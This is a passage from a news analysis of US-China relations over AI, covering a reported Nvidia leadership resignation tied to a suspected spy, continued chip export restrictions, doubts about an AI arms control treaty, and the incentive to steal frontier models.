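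The head of the chipmaker Nvidia had just resigned after reports of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, but Bessent said the two leaders didn't discuss it. This is one small sign that a spy scandal need not lead to a confrontation when both governments want their talks to go well, though a stolen frontier model might be harder to ignore.

None of this limits how far either country can develop its AI or how it may use a lead, so it does little to weaken a rival's main reason to steal or attack. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Bessent also said Washington would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The restrictions slow China's efforts to keep pace by buying and building, which makes theft more attractive by comparison. However, China has not bought all the chips it could. Trump and Xi expect to meet next in December, at the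 G20 summit in Miami.
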